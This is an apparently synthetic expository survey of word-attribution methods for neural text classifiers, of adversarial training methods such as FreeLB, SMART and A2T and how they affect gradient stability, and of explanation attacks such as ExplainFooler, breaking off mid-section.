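# Attribution stability and saliency quality in adversarially trained text classifiers

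## Word attributions, adversarial examples and three ways an explanation can be good

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. For example, it might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its millions of internal numbers. Researchers therefore often explain a decision with an attribution map, a list of numbers showing how much each word contributed to the prediction.

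Neural classifiers have a second weakness: a change of wording that no reader would care about can flip the prediction. Adversarial training, a common remedy, exposes the network to such changes during training until they no longer flip its predictions. Whether this also produces better attribution maps depends on what "better" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

### From words to class scores

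A network must first turn words into numbers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a set-up in which each word starts as a one-hot vector, a long row of zeros with a single 1 in that word's slot. An embedding matrix turns this into the word's embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that training adjusts so that words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. An encoder combines the embeddings of the whole text, and a last layer turns the result into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

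Four encoders recur in this literature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the words in order and keeps a memory of what it has read; a BiLSTM does this in both directions. A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides filters over windows of neighbouring words and keeps each filter's strongest response. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each word's representation draws on all the others at every layer. It is pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, and users then fine-tune it for their own task. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text.

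*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023), a paper on medical text classifiers, describes a classifier as an embedding step E followed by a network f that does everything else. The split matters because f has gradients and E does not. One can change the embedding of "clever" by a hundredth and compute the effect on the score, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "clever" to "smart". Gradient-based explanations therefore initially describe embeddings and have to be translated back into explanations about words.

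### Scoring words with gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to a word's embedding is a list of slopes, one per dimension, each giving how fast the score changes as the value in that dimension changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) borrowed a method called gradient saliency from computer vision. They took the absolute value of every slope, for all 60 dimensions of every word, and plotted the results as a heat map, called a saliency map. For "I hate the movie", all three recurrent networks they tested had high values at "hate".

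Slopes measure sensitivity, which differs from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. If final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, the second has the steeper slope. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each slope by the actual input gives that input's contribution. For a word, this gradient times input score is the dot product of the word's gradient and its embedding.

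A map needs one number per word, and the way a word's dimensions are combined into that number affects the result. The two usual methods are a sum and the L2 norm. A sum keeps the sign, so a word can count against the prediction, but opposite entries cancel, so 0.6 and −0.6 sum to zero. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) gives about 0.85 for the same pair, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

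Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the norm with the mean, which ranks the words of a text in the same order as the sum. On a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input averaged 0.796 across their tests with the norm and 0.364 with the mean, while random scores averaged 0.201. They guess that averaging over so many dimensions smooths out the differences between words. Two papers can therefore both report "gradient times input" on the same model but use very different maps.

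Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and average the gradient along the way. For input number i and a model F:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

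Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The usual baseline for text is a row of all-zero embeddings. No real sentence looks like that, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so that zero is the natural limit of unimportance. IG also has a property called completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline. (That holds for sums over dimensions. Taking norms destroys it.)

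### Where the methods agree and where they part

Suppose a sentiment model only adds up word weights: 1.5 for "clever", 0.2 for "film" and −0.1 for "a". Each word is a single input, 1 if present and 0 if absent. "A clever film" scores 1.6, which is positive.

The slope for "clever" is 1.5 everywhere. Gradient times input gives 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. IG with a zero baseline gives (1 − 0) times the average slope, which is also 1.5. The other two words work the same way, so both methods return 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to the full 1.6. Ancona and colleagues prove that a family of methods including these two all give the same result on a linear model. They also found that a shallow network trained on film reviews was so close to linear that the choice of method made no difference.

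Gradient times input usually works less well for deep networks, and one reason is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the input alone raised the output. IG averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2 and multiplies it by the input, which gives 1. A sentiment classifier that is already confident can saturate in the same way, with slopes near zero at the words that made it confident.

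The other reason is interaction between inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. IG with a zero baseline attributes half the output to each input. Gradient times input attributes 1 to each, for a total of 2, which is twice the model's output. If the baseline already contains the first input, IG attributes the whole output to the second. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so it is hard to speak of a single attribution map for a classifier.

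### LIME and attention

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) needs no gradients. It deletes random subsets of words from the text, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps the result readable. On the toy sentiment model, LIME with room for three words would again recover 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1. On a deep network, it returns a linear approximation near the text, which can be poor if the network is strongly nonlinear there.

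LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier can give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues regard the method as fairly robust to it. Either way, anyone measuring how much LIME attributions change when the text changes first has to know how much they vary between runs on the same text.

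Attention weights are the easiest candidate explanation to obtain, since many classifiers already compute them. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight and uses these weights, which add up to 1, to average the representations at those positions. Jain and Wallace tested whether a high weight means that a word mattered to the prediction. They compared attention weights with gradient scores in BiLSTM classifiers using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Tau averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the weight fell on "waste". They constructed a quite different set of weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction stayed essentially the same.

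Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), replied that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it might serve as one. But Bastings and Filippova, in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), raise a simpler objection to attention that seems hard to answer. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, and by then the representation at "film" may already contain much of the information from "clever". A method that follows the computation from input to output therefore seems a better way to find out which input words mattered.

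### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, in a way that should not change its label, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In text, the standard alteration is a synonym swap. If a classifier labels "a clever film" positive but "a smart film" negative, the second text is an adversarial example, because a reader would consider both positive. Adversarial training searches for damaging alterations of the training texts, either word swaps or small shifts of the embeddings, and trains the network to label the altered texts correctly.

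Swapping a word can also change a classifier's attribution map without changing the predicted label. Ivankay and colleagues show a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft that contains the words "much better or happier". When they replaced "happier" with "anything", an ordinarily trained classifier kept its prediction at full confidence, but the attribution map largely reversed, with words that had counted for the prediction now counting against it.

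### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution stability is how little the attribution map changes when the text changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Ivankay and colleagues make this precise with a ratio. For a text s and a slightly changed text s̃ with the same predicted class, they divide the distance between the two maps by the distance between the two texts, and take the largest value over all permitted changes:

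r(s) = max over s̃ of d[A(s̃), A(s)] / d_s(s̃, s)

A large r means low stability. The condition on the prediction is essential because a map *should* change when an attack changes the decision, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on image classifiers.

The standard definitions of the other two properties come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For attribution maps, researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with the words a person would pick as reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two properties separate and on excluding human judgement of explanations from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking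 whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map.

An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. A map that always gives the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 is perfectly stable, because no synonym swap changes it. It is also worthless, because one could write it down without running the classifier. For "a clever film", it gives the top score to "a", which counts slightly against the verdict in the toy model.

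A faithful map can be implausible, and this is often when it is most useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied partly on "Posting", a word from the message header that appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. The map was useful because it revealed this reliance on a word no person would give as a reason. Conversely, a map that marks every emotional word in a review, whatever the classifier computes, would seem plausible to most readers but would be faithful only by chance. Atanasova and colleagues also found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily have high agreement with human annotators.

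Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the literature rests on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. Stability is then necessary for faithfulness but still not sufficient, as the first-word map shows.

But a faithful attribution map sometimes has to change sharply even when the prediction doesn't. Imagine a classifier whose score is the largest single word weight in the text, with weights of 1.5 for "clever", 1.4 for "moving" and 0 for "witty", a word it never learned. In "a clever, moving film", all the credit belongs to "clever". Replacing "clever" with "witty" lowers the score only from 1.5 to 1.4, so the prediction stays the same, but all the credit now belongs to "moving". The instability is in the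 classifier, and an attribution method that smoothed it over would misrepresent what the classifier does.

Adversarial training is interesting for explanations because it changes the classifier but not the attribution method. In image models, it tends to produce saliency maps that look cleaner. For text classifiers, we need to check separately whether it makes word scores more stable, more faithful to the model, and easier for people to make sense of. A cleaner look bears most directly on the third property, and an improvement there would not establish the other two.

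## How text classifiers are adversarially trained, and what that does to their gradients

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ until its loss on the training texts is low. For classifiers the loss L is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each text's loss with the worst loss in a neighbourhood of that text:

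min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the embeddings of the text, y is its label, and δ is a shift of the embeddings. The length of the shift is at most ε, so the shifted embeddings stay within a ball of radius ε around X. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand that attack. For attacks that swap words, the set of texts that permitted swaps can produce replaces the ball.

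Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, and training methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. None of the methods below includes the attribution map in its objective, so any effect on explanations is a side effect.

### Shifting the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea from images to text with a single gradient step. They compute the gradient g of log p with respect to all the embeddings in the text, then move a distance ε in the opposite direction:

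r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂

If the network were linear, shifting the embeddings by ε along the gradient of the loss would raise the loss more than any other shift of that length. Because ε limits the shift across the whole text, words with larger gradients move further. For example, if the gradient has length 4 at "clever", 3 at "film" and zero elsewhere, an ε of 1 moves "clever" by 0.8 and "film" by 0.6. The network then trains on the ordinary loss plus the loss at the shifted embeddings.

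Because the embeddings are trainable, a network could weaken the adversarial shifts just by making its embeddings larger. If it doubled all its embeddings and halved the weights applied to them, its predictions would stay the same, but a shift of length ε would have half the effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalizing the embeddings so that each dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 over the words of the training texts.

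On IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate of an LSTM from 7.39% to 6.21%. Training with random shifts lowered it only to 7.20%, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss. Adversarial training also made "bad" the nineteenth nearest neighbour of "good" in the embedding space. It was the third nearest after standard training, presumably because the two words fit the same grammatical slots.

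Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to stabilize the classifier and improve its accuracy on ordinary texts. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a shifted embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker who types text has no access to the embedding layer.

The same paper adapts virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. This method looks for the shift that most changes the network's own output, measured by the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), and trains the network to reduce that change. With no shift, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the method takes the gradient at a tiny random shift instead. Because unlabelled reviews can contribute to training, the error on IMDB fell further, to 5.91%. On Rotten Tomatoes, with under 10,000 labelled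 snippets and nearly 8 million unlabelled texts, the error rose from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts outweighed the labelled ones.

FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, takes several smaller steps instead of one:

δ_{t+1} = Π[ δ_t + α g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖ ]

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back to the edge of the ball if it has left it. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training for images. It takes a lot of computation, since every step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. But each backward pass can also produce the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra work. FreeLB updates the parameters once, using the average of these gradients, so the network trains on every intermediate shift and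 not only on the last one.

Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps and, on most tasks, a radius between 0.15 and 0.6 for the whole sentence. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use FreeLB, with the original range of radii, as the adversarial-training baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*.

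Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the loss could rise in the neighbourhood of held-out texts that all their models classified correctly. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 for standard training, 0.00014 for FreeLB and 0.0128 for ordinary PGD training, about twenty times the standard figure. PGD training reduced the rise on the two other tasks they checked, and the spread around all these medians was very large. Still, the CoLA result suggests that adversarial training doesn't always limit how far the loss can rise near a text, even though this is the measure closest to its own objective.

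*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is the largest change in the output distribution, measured by symmetrized KL divergence, that can result from shifting a training text's embeddings by at most 0.00001 per coordinate. The search for this shift takes one step. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as controlling the network's local Lipschitz continuity, meaning how fast its output can change near a training text. A second component stops any single update from changing the network's predictions too much. With BERT, accuracy on RTE (a small task about whether one sentence follows from another) rose from 63.5% to 71.2%.

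### What "interpretable" adversarial training means

Two papers on embedding shifts have "interpretable" in their titles, which could mislead readers interested in explanations. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) wanted to make the attack itself interpretable. Miyato and colleagues' method can shift a word's embedding in any direction. Sato and colleagues compute the directions from each word to its ten nearest neighbours and allow only shifts that are weighted sums of these directions. If most of the weight at "clever" is on the direction towards "smart", one can describe the attack as pushing "clever" towards "smart".

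Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object that a weighted sum of ten directions is still hard to interpret, especially since negative weights can push a word away from its neighbours. Their method projects each shift onto the single neighbour direction it fits best and drops the smallest shifts in the text. They used a language model to measure the perplexity of the results, which is higher for less probable texts. Average perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 119.0 for their shifted reviews, and 123.9 for reviews shifted by the method of Sato and colleagues.

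In both papers, then, "interpretable" describes the perturbation. Neither makes any claim that the trained classifier has better attribution maps. (A word that moves towards "smart" also usually stops well short of it.)

### Swapping real words

Word-substitution training has to search a set of texts rather than a ball. A text of N words with M substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For 20 words and 10 substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰, which is too many to test, so attacks rank the words by importance and try substitutes for the most important ones first.

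Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack cheap enough to run repeatedly during training. They call the method A2T, for "attacking to training". The attack on one text works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, and rank the words by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. BERT splits some words into pieces, in which case the word gets the average over its pieces.
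2. Take the words in that order and try substitutes from a list of nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space.
3. Reject a substitute if it is a different part of speech, or if a small network called DistilBERT, trained to judge the similarity of sentences, scores the new text as too far from the original.
4. Continue until the prediction flips or the options run out.

The second step uses counter-fitting to correct ordinary word embeddings. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), another paper on training with synonym swaps, explains that ordinary embeddings place some antonyms close together and that counter-fitting helps remove them from a word's neighbourhood. Without it, an attack could replace "good" with "bad", and the changed prediction would count as a success.

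The ranking in the first step is a gradient saliency map of the loss instead of the class score. Earlier attacks such as TextFooler rank words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the classifier, which can take hundreds of passes for a long review. A2T ranks them with one forward and one backward pass. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Because A2T uses this gradient ranking, its training concentrates on swapping the words with high saliency at the time of the attack.

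A2T trains the network for one ordinary epoch (a pass through the data) and then three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, it shuffles the training set and attacks one text after another until the number of successful adversarial examples reaches 20% of the set, or 4,000 for IMDB's 20,000 training reviews. The network then trains on the originals and the adversarial examples together. Stopping at 20% reduces computation, and when Yoo and Qi varied the percentage, the model trained at 20% was also more robust than those trained with more adversarial examples.

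Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, in which a BERT language model proposes words that fit the context. These words read smoothly but may change the meaning. For example, "terrible" fits in most places where "wonderful" does. The variant lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.97% to 93.05%, while A2T raised it to 94.49%. They also report that A2T improved interpretability, based on an erasure test of LIME explanations.

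### Covering every synonym at once

A2T trains on one altered version of a text at a time, while other methods try to cover all the permitted swaps together. One way is to take the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and form their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. ASCC does this, then searches the hull for the worst point and trains on it. The search is continuous, as in FreeLB, but the synonyms determine the region's shape and size.

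Certified training gives a proof that no permitted swap can change the prediction. Interval bound propagation encloses a word's possible embeddings in a box, then computes each unit's possible range of values, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the prediction is certified. Randomized smoothing combines the classifier's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the text and derives a statistical guarantee from them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes one such method, SAFER, which draws its alterations from synonym sets extended with near neighbours in an embedding space.

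These guarantees usually depend on knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared many defences under the same attacks and tested this assumption on AG News, a set of short news items. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% when it had the attacker's synonym set and 31.8% when it had a different one. ASCC's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 28.2%.

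### How much robustness the training gives

The phrase "adversarially trained" is a poor indication of how hard a classifier is to fool. Yoo and Qi's results for BERT depend heavily on the attack and the data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of film reviews (IMDB and the much shorter MR), on Yelp reviews, and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

| Attack | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
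|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | standard | 42.9 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 53.3 |
| A2T | A2T | 12.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| TextFooler | standard | 85.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 | 97.5 |
| TextFooler | A2T | 66.0 | 90.6 | 57.9 | 92.2 |

The improvement on IMDB is large against the attack used in training, but TextFooler still succeeds on two thirds of the IMDB reviews. Its success rate falls by one point on MR and rises slightly on Yelp. Yoo and Qi strictly limit their own attack to keep the altered texts close to the originals, so a network that resists it has not necessarily been trained on the looser changes that TextFooler permits. The A2T-trained MR model is barely more robust to TextFooler than the standard one, so finding that its attribution maps were no better would hardly count against adversarial training in general.

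How the attack is run also matters, because adversarial examples made for one network are a weak test of another. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the standard IMDB model and gave them to the A2T-trained model, which classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Some of the robustness gain may come from the extra training texts rather than the attack used to generate them. Adding the same number of new texts with SSMBA, a non-adversarial data-augmentation method, lowered the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 29.5%. A study that credits adversarial training with an effect on explanations would need a similar control.

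Embedding-space training varies just as widely. On AG News, Li, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% for standard BERT and 31.6% for FreeLB. When they removed the limit on the radius and took 30 steps, a variant they call FreeLB++, accuracy under attack rose to 51.5%, and accuracy on the unaltered texts rose from 94.7% to 95.1%. They give 0.01 as a typical radius for FreeLB, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.15 to 0.6 on most of their tasks, so two sets of results reported "for FreeLB" may come from training with very different radii.

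A high robustness figure can also reflect how little information the attacker gets. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 31.8% when Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from its altered copies, and 78.6% when they counted votes instead. TextFooler uses the drop in scores to guide its substitutions, and vote shares often don't move until the decision is about to change. The underlying classifier was no steadier with voting, so there is no reason to expect its gradients to be steadier.

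### Why the training might steady gradients

A gradient saliency map consists of slopes, so it is stable when the slopes change slowly from one text to the next. The rate at which a slope changes is called curvature. If the curvature of the class score f is at most B everywhere between two sets of embeddings x and x′, then

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ B ‖x′ − x‖

The gradient can change by at most the curvature bound times the size of the step, just as a car's speed can change by at most its maximum acceleration times the time elapsed.

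Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a paper on image classifiers, work this out for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x) times w. Between x and x′, the factor H′ changes by at most the largest value of |H″| times |w·(x′ − x)|, and the latter is at most ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖. Multiplying by the length of w gives

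‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Suppose H is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Its largest second derivative is about 0.096. If the weight vector has norm 4, an input step of size 0.1 can change the gradient by at most about 0.15. If training halves the weights, this limit falls to a quarter, about 0.04.

Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss in a ball around the text. When the ball is small, that loss is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖, the loss at the text plus the radius times the steepness, so training penalizes steep slopes. In a larger ball, a slope that starts gentle but steepens nearby also raises the worst loss, so there is some pressure against curvature as well. Yoo and Qi found a related effect in BERT. After A2T training, its internal representations of an original text and its adversarial version were closer together on average, for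 all six attacks they tried. This is encouraging, but it concerns representations rather than gradients.

Adversarial training constrains saliency maps less than it seems to, because it penalizes the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the score. With two classes, the loss gradient is 1 − p times as long as the score gradient, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class and the score is its log-odds. When the network classifies a text correctly with 99% confidence, the loss gradient is only a hundredth as long as the score gradient. The network can therefore reduce its adversarial loss by becoming more confident, while leaving the score gradient largely unchanged.

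The one-layer result is limited for text because the gradient in that network always points along w. A change in the input multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the ranking of the words by gradient saliency never changes. The instability that worries users of attribution maps, where credit moves from one word to another, can only occur in a network with more structure. The general inequality still holds there, but B no longer has a simple formula. In a network with ReLU units, the slopes jump at the kinks, so no finite B exists.

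Zhu and colleagues argue for FreeLB over PGD training by citing earlier work in which training deep networks with few PGD steps left highly non-linear loss surfaces around the inputs. But FreeLB also takes only two or three steps in most of their experiments, and SMART takes one.

### Synonyms outside the ball

Even if training lowers the curvature inside the ball, a synonym swap may be a much longer step than any the network trained on. The normalized embeddings of Miyato and colleagues allow a rough estimate. With 256 dimensions of variance 1, two words drawn at random from the IMDB reviews are typically about 23 apart (the square root of 2 × 256). A perturbation of size ε = 5 worked well, but it applies to an entire review. Spread evenly over the average review of 239 words, it moves each word by about 0.3. Synonyms are closer together than random words, but probably still more than 0.3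 apart.

Evidence from other models supports this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers shifts of up to 0.001 or 0.002 per coordinate in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. These are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token (a word or piece of a word) for another. The radius in SMART is a hundredth of the lower value, but it applies to a larger model, whose embeddings may be spaced differently. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) checks more directly, by finding the vocabulary token nearest to each embedding after a continuous adversarial shift. On every task, this was the original token at every position.

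Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can shift embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only change the text, which is true if the perturbation ball contains the synonyms' embeddings. If it doesn't, each attacker can reach points that the other can't. Benchmark results from Li, Xu and colleagues are consistent with neither attacker being strictly stronger. Under TextFooler, FreeLB training gave lower accuracy than training on adversarial texts for AG News (31.6% against 38.6%) but higher accuracy for IMDB (29.4% against 19.0%).

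Despite this gap, FreeLB makes predictions more robust to real word swaps, and wider perturbation balls help more, so flatness near a text seems to extend some way beyond the trained region. Accuracy under attack can't show whether the gradients are also steady there.

This problem is worse for Integrated Gradients, because it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the text. In Miyato and colleagues' normalized space, an all-zero baseline is about 250 away from a review of average length, so a ball of radius 5 around the review covers the last 2% of that path.

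Word-substitution training avoids the problem of distance because its examples contain real synonyms, but those examples are isolated points. Training the network to give nearly the same score to "a clever film" and "a smart film" constrains its score at those two points, but not its gradient at either. Convex-hull training also covers the space between synonyms, which makes it the more promising of the two methods for gradients, at least where its synonym sets match the swaps tried later.

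### Steady predictions with unsteady gradients

Even if the synonym lies inside the trained region and the network trains on exactly this swap, the saliency map can still change completely, because the loss depends on the output and not on the gradient. A function can stay almost constant while its slope varies widely. For example, 0.01 × sin(10,000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope ranges from −100 to 100.

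The earlier classifier that scores a text by its strongest word alone is a less artificial example. Suppose that in "a clever, moving film", "clever" now provides evidence of 2.1 and "moving" 2.0. The logistic function turns the score of 2.1 into a confidence of 0.89. Replacing "clever" with a synonym whose evidence is 1.9 makes "moving" the strongest word. The confidence falls only to 0.88, but all the saliency shifts to "moving".

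The attack changes a word, but the loss rises only from 0.116 to 0.127, which is an excellent result by the standard of adversarial training. Because the loss is still so low, further training on this example would change the classifier very little.

The sharp switch from one word to the other isn't essential to the example. If a and b are the evidence from the two words, the score ½ ln(e^{2a} + e^{2b}) is a smooth blend that also leans towards the larger one. The two classifiers compare as follows on the same swap:

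| Score | Confidence before and after | First word's share of the gradient before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0.89, 0.88 | 100%, 0% |
| Smooth blend | 0.92, 0.91 | 55%, 45% |

The predictions are about equally robust, but one saliency map turns over completely and the other barely moves. (The top-ranked word changes in both, so a measure that only compares rankings would miss the difference.)

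Adversarial training in embedding space slightly favors the second classifier, the blend. An attacker who can lower the evidence by a total length of 0.05 reduces the first classifier's score by 0.05 and the second's by about 0.036, because the blend spreads its reliance over both words. This is probably the best argument for expecting steadier saliency maps from adversarial training. But both classifiers are already confident, so the difference in loss is only about 0.003, and a slightly better fit to the training data elsewhere could easily outweigh it. To exclude the first classifier reliably, the objective would have to compare attributions before and after the swap, as some training methods do.

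## How to attack an explanation without changing the prediction, and how to score the damage

Ordinary adversarial training never compares attribution maps, so researchers have to test afterwards how much a classifier's maps can change. Trying a few synonym swaps by hand gives an idea of the typical case. To find bad cases, researchers run an explanation attack, which searches for a small edit to the text that changes the attribution map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same.

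Like A2T, an explanation attack ranks the words and tries substitutes for the highest-ranked ones, subject to constraints. An ordinary attack aims to flip the prediction, but an explanation attack rejects any substitute that does so and instead maximizes the distance between the attribution maps of the original and altered texts.

Such a search can show that a map is unstable but not that it is stable, because a better search might succeed where this one failed. A new attack can therefore make the same classifier look less stable than earlier attacks did.

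### Measuring the distance between two maps

Suppose a classifier gives the four words of "a clever, moving film" importance scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. Someone then replaces "clever" with "smart". The prediction stays positive, but the scores change to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the most important word is now "film", where before it was "clever".

Cosine similarity treats each map as an arrow and measures the angle between the two. It is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the lengths of both arrows:

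(0.1×0.3 + 0.7×0.1 + 0.2×0.2 + 0.4×0.6) / (√0.70 × √0.50) = 0.38 / 0.59 = 0.64

The Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's mean from its scores. Here it is −0.23.

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. If d_i is the difference between word i's ranks in the two maps and n is the number of words, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)). The rank differences here are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which gives 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Kendall's tau is the number of word pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Two of the six pairs here keep their order and four reverse it, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored words that the two maps have in common. The top two words were "clever" and "film" and are now "film" and "a", so the overlap is 0.5.

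| Score | This pair | Average for unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.64 | 0 if signs are random, well above 0 if no score is negative |
| Pearson | −0.23 | 0 |
| Spearman | −0.40 | 0 |
| Spearman with negative values set to 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.33 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A cosine of 0.64 seems to indicate fairly similar maps, while all the correlations indicate a partial reversal. The cosine is high because none of the scores are negative, so the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. Even two unrelated maps of a long text would have a cosine of about 0.75 if their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same problem affects attention weights and saliency maps made from absolute slopes, which are never negative.

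Rank correlations count a reshuffling among unimportant words as much as a change at the top, and most words in a 200-word review have scores near zero. Top-k overlap leaves out the unimportant words but can jump when two words with nearly equal scores swap places at the cut-off.

### ExplainFooler

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the TextFooler attack to explanations. The adapted attack, ExplainFooler, ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space as replacements.

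A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word and close to it in that space. The new sentence must keep the same predicted class, and its vector must be close enough to the old sentence's under the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The attack skips stop words such as "the", changes no word twice, and ends when it has replaced half the text.

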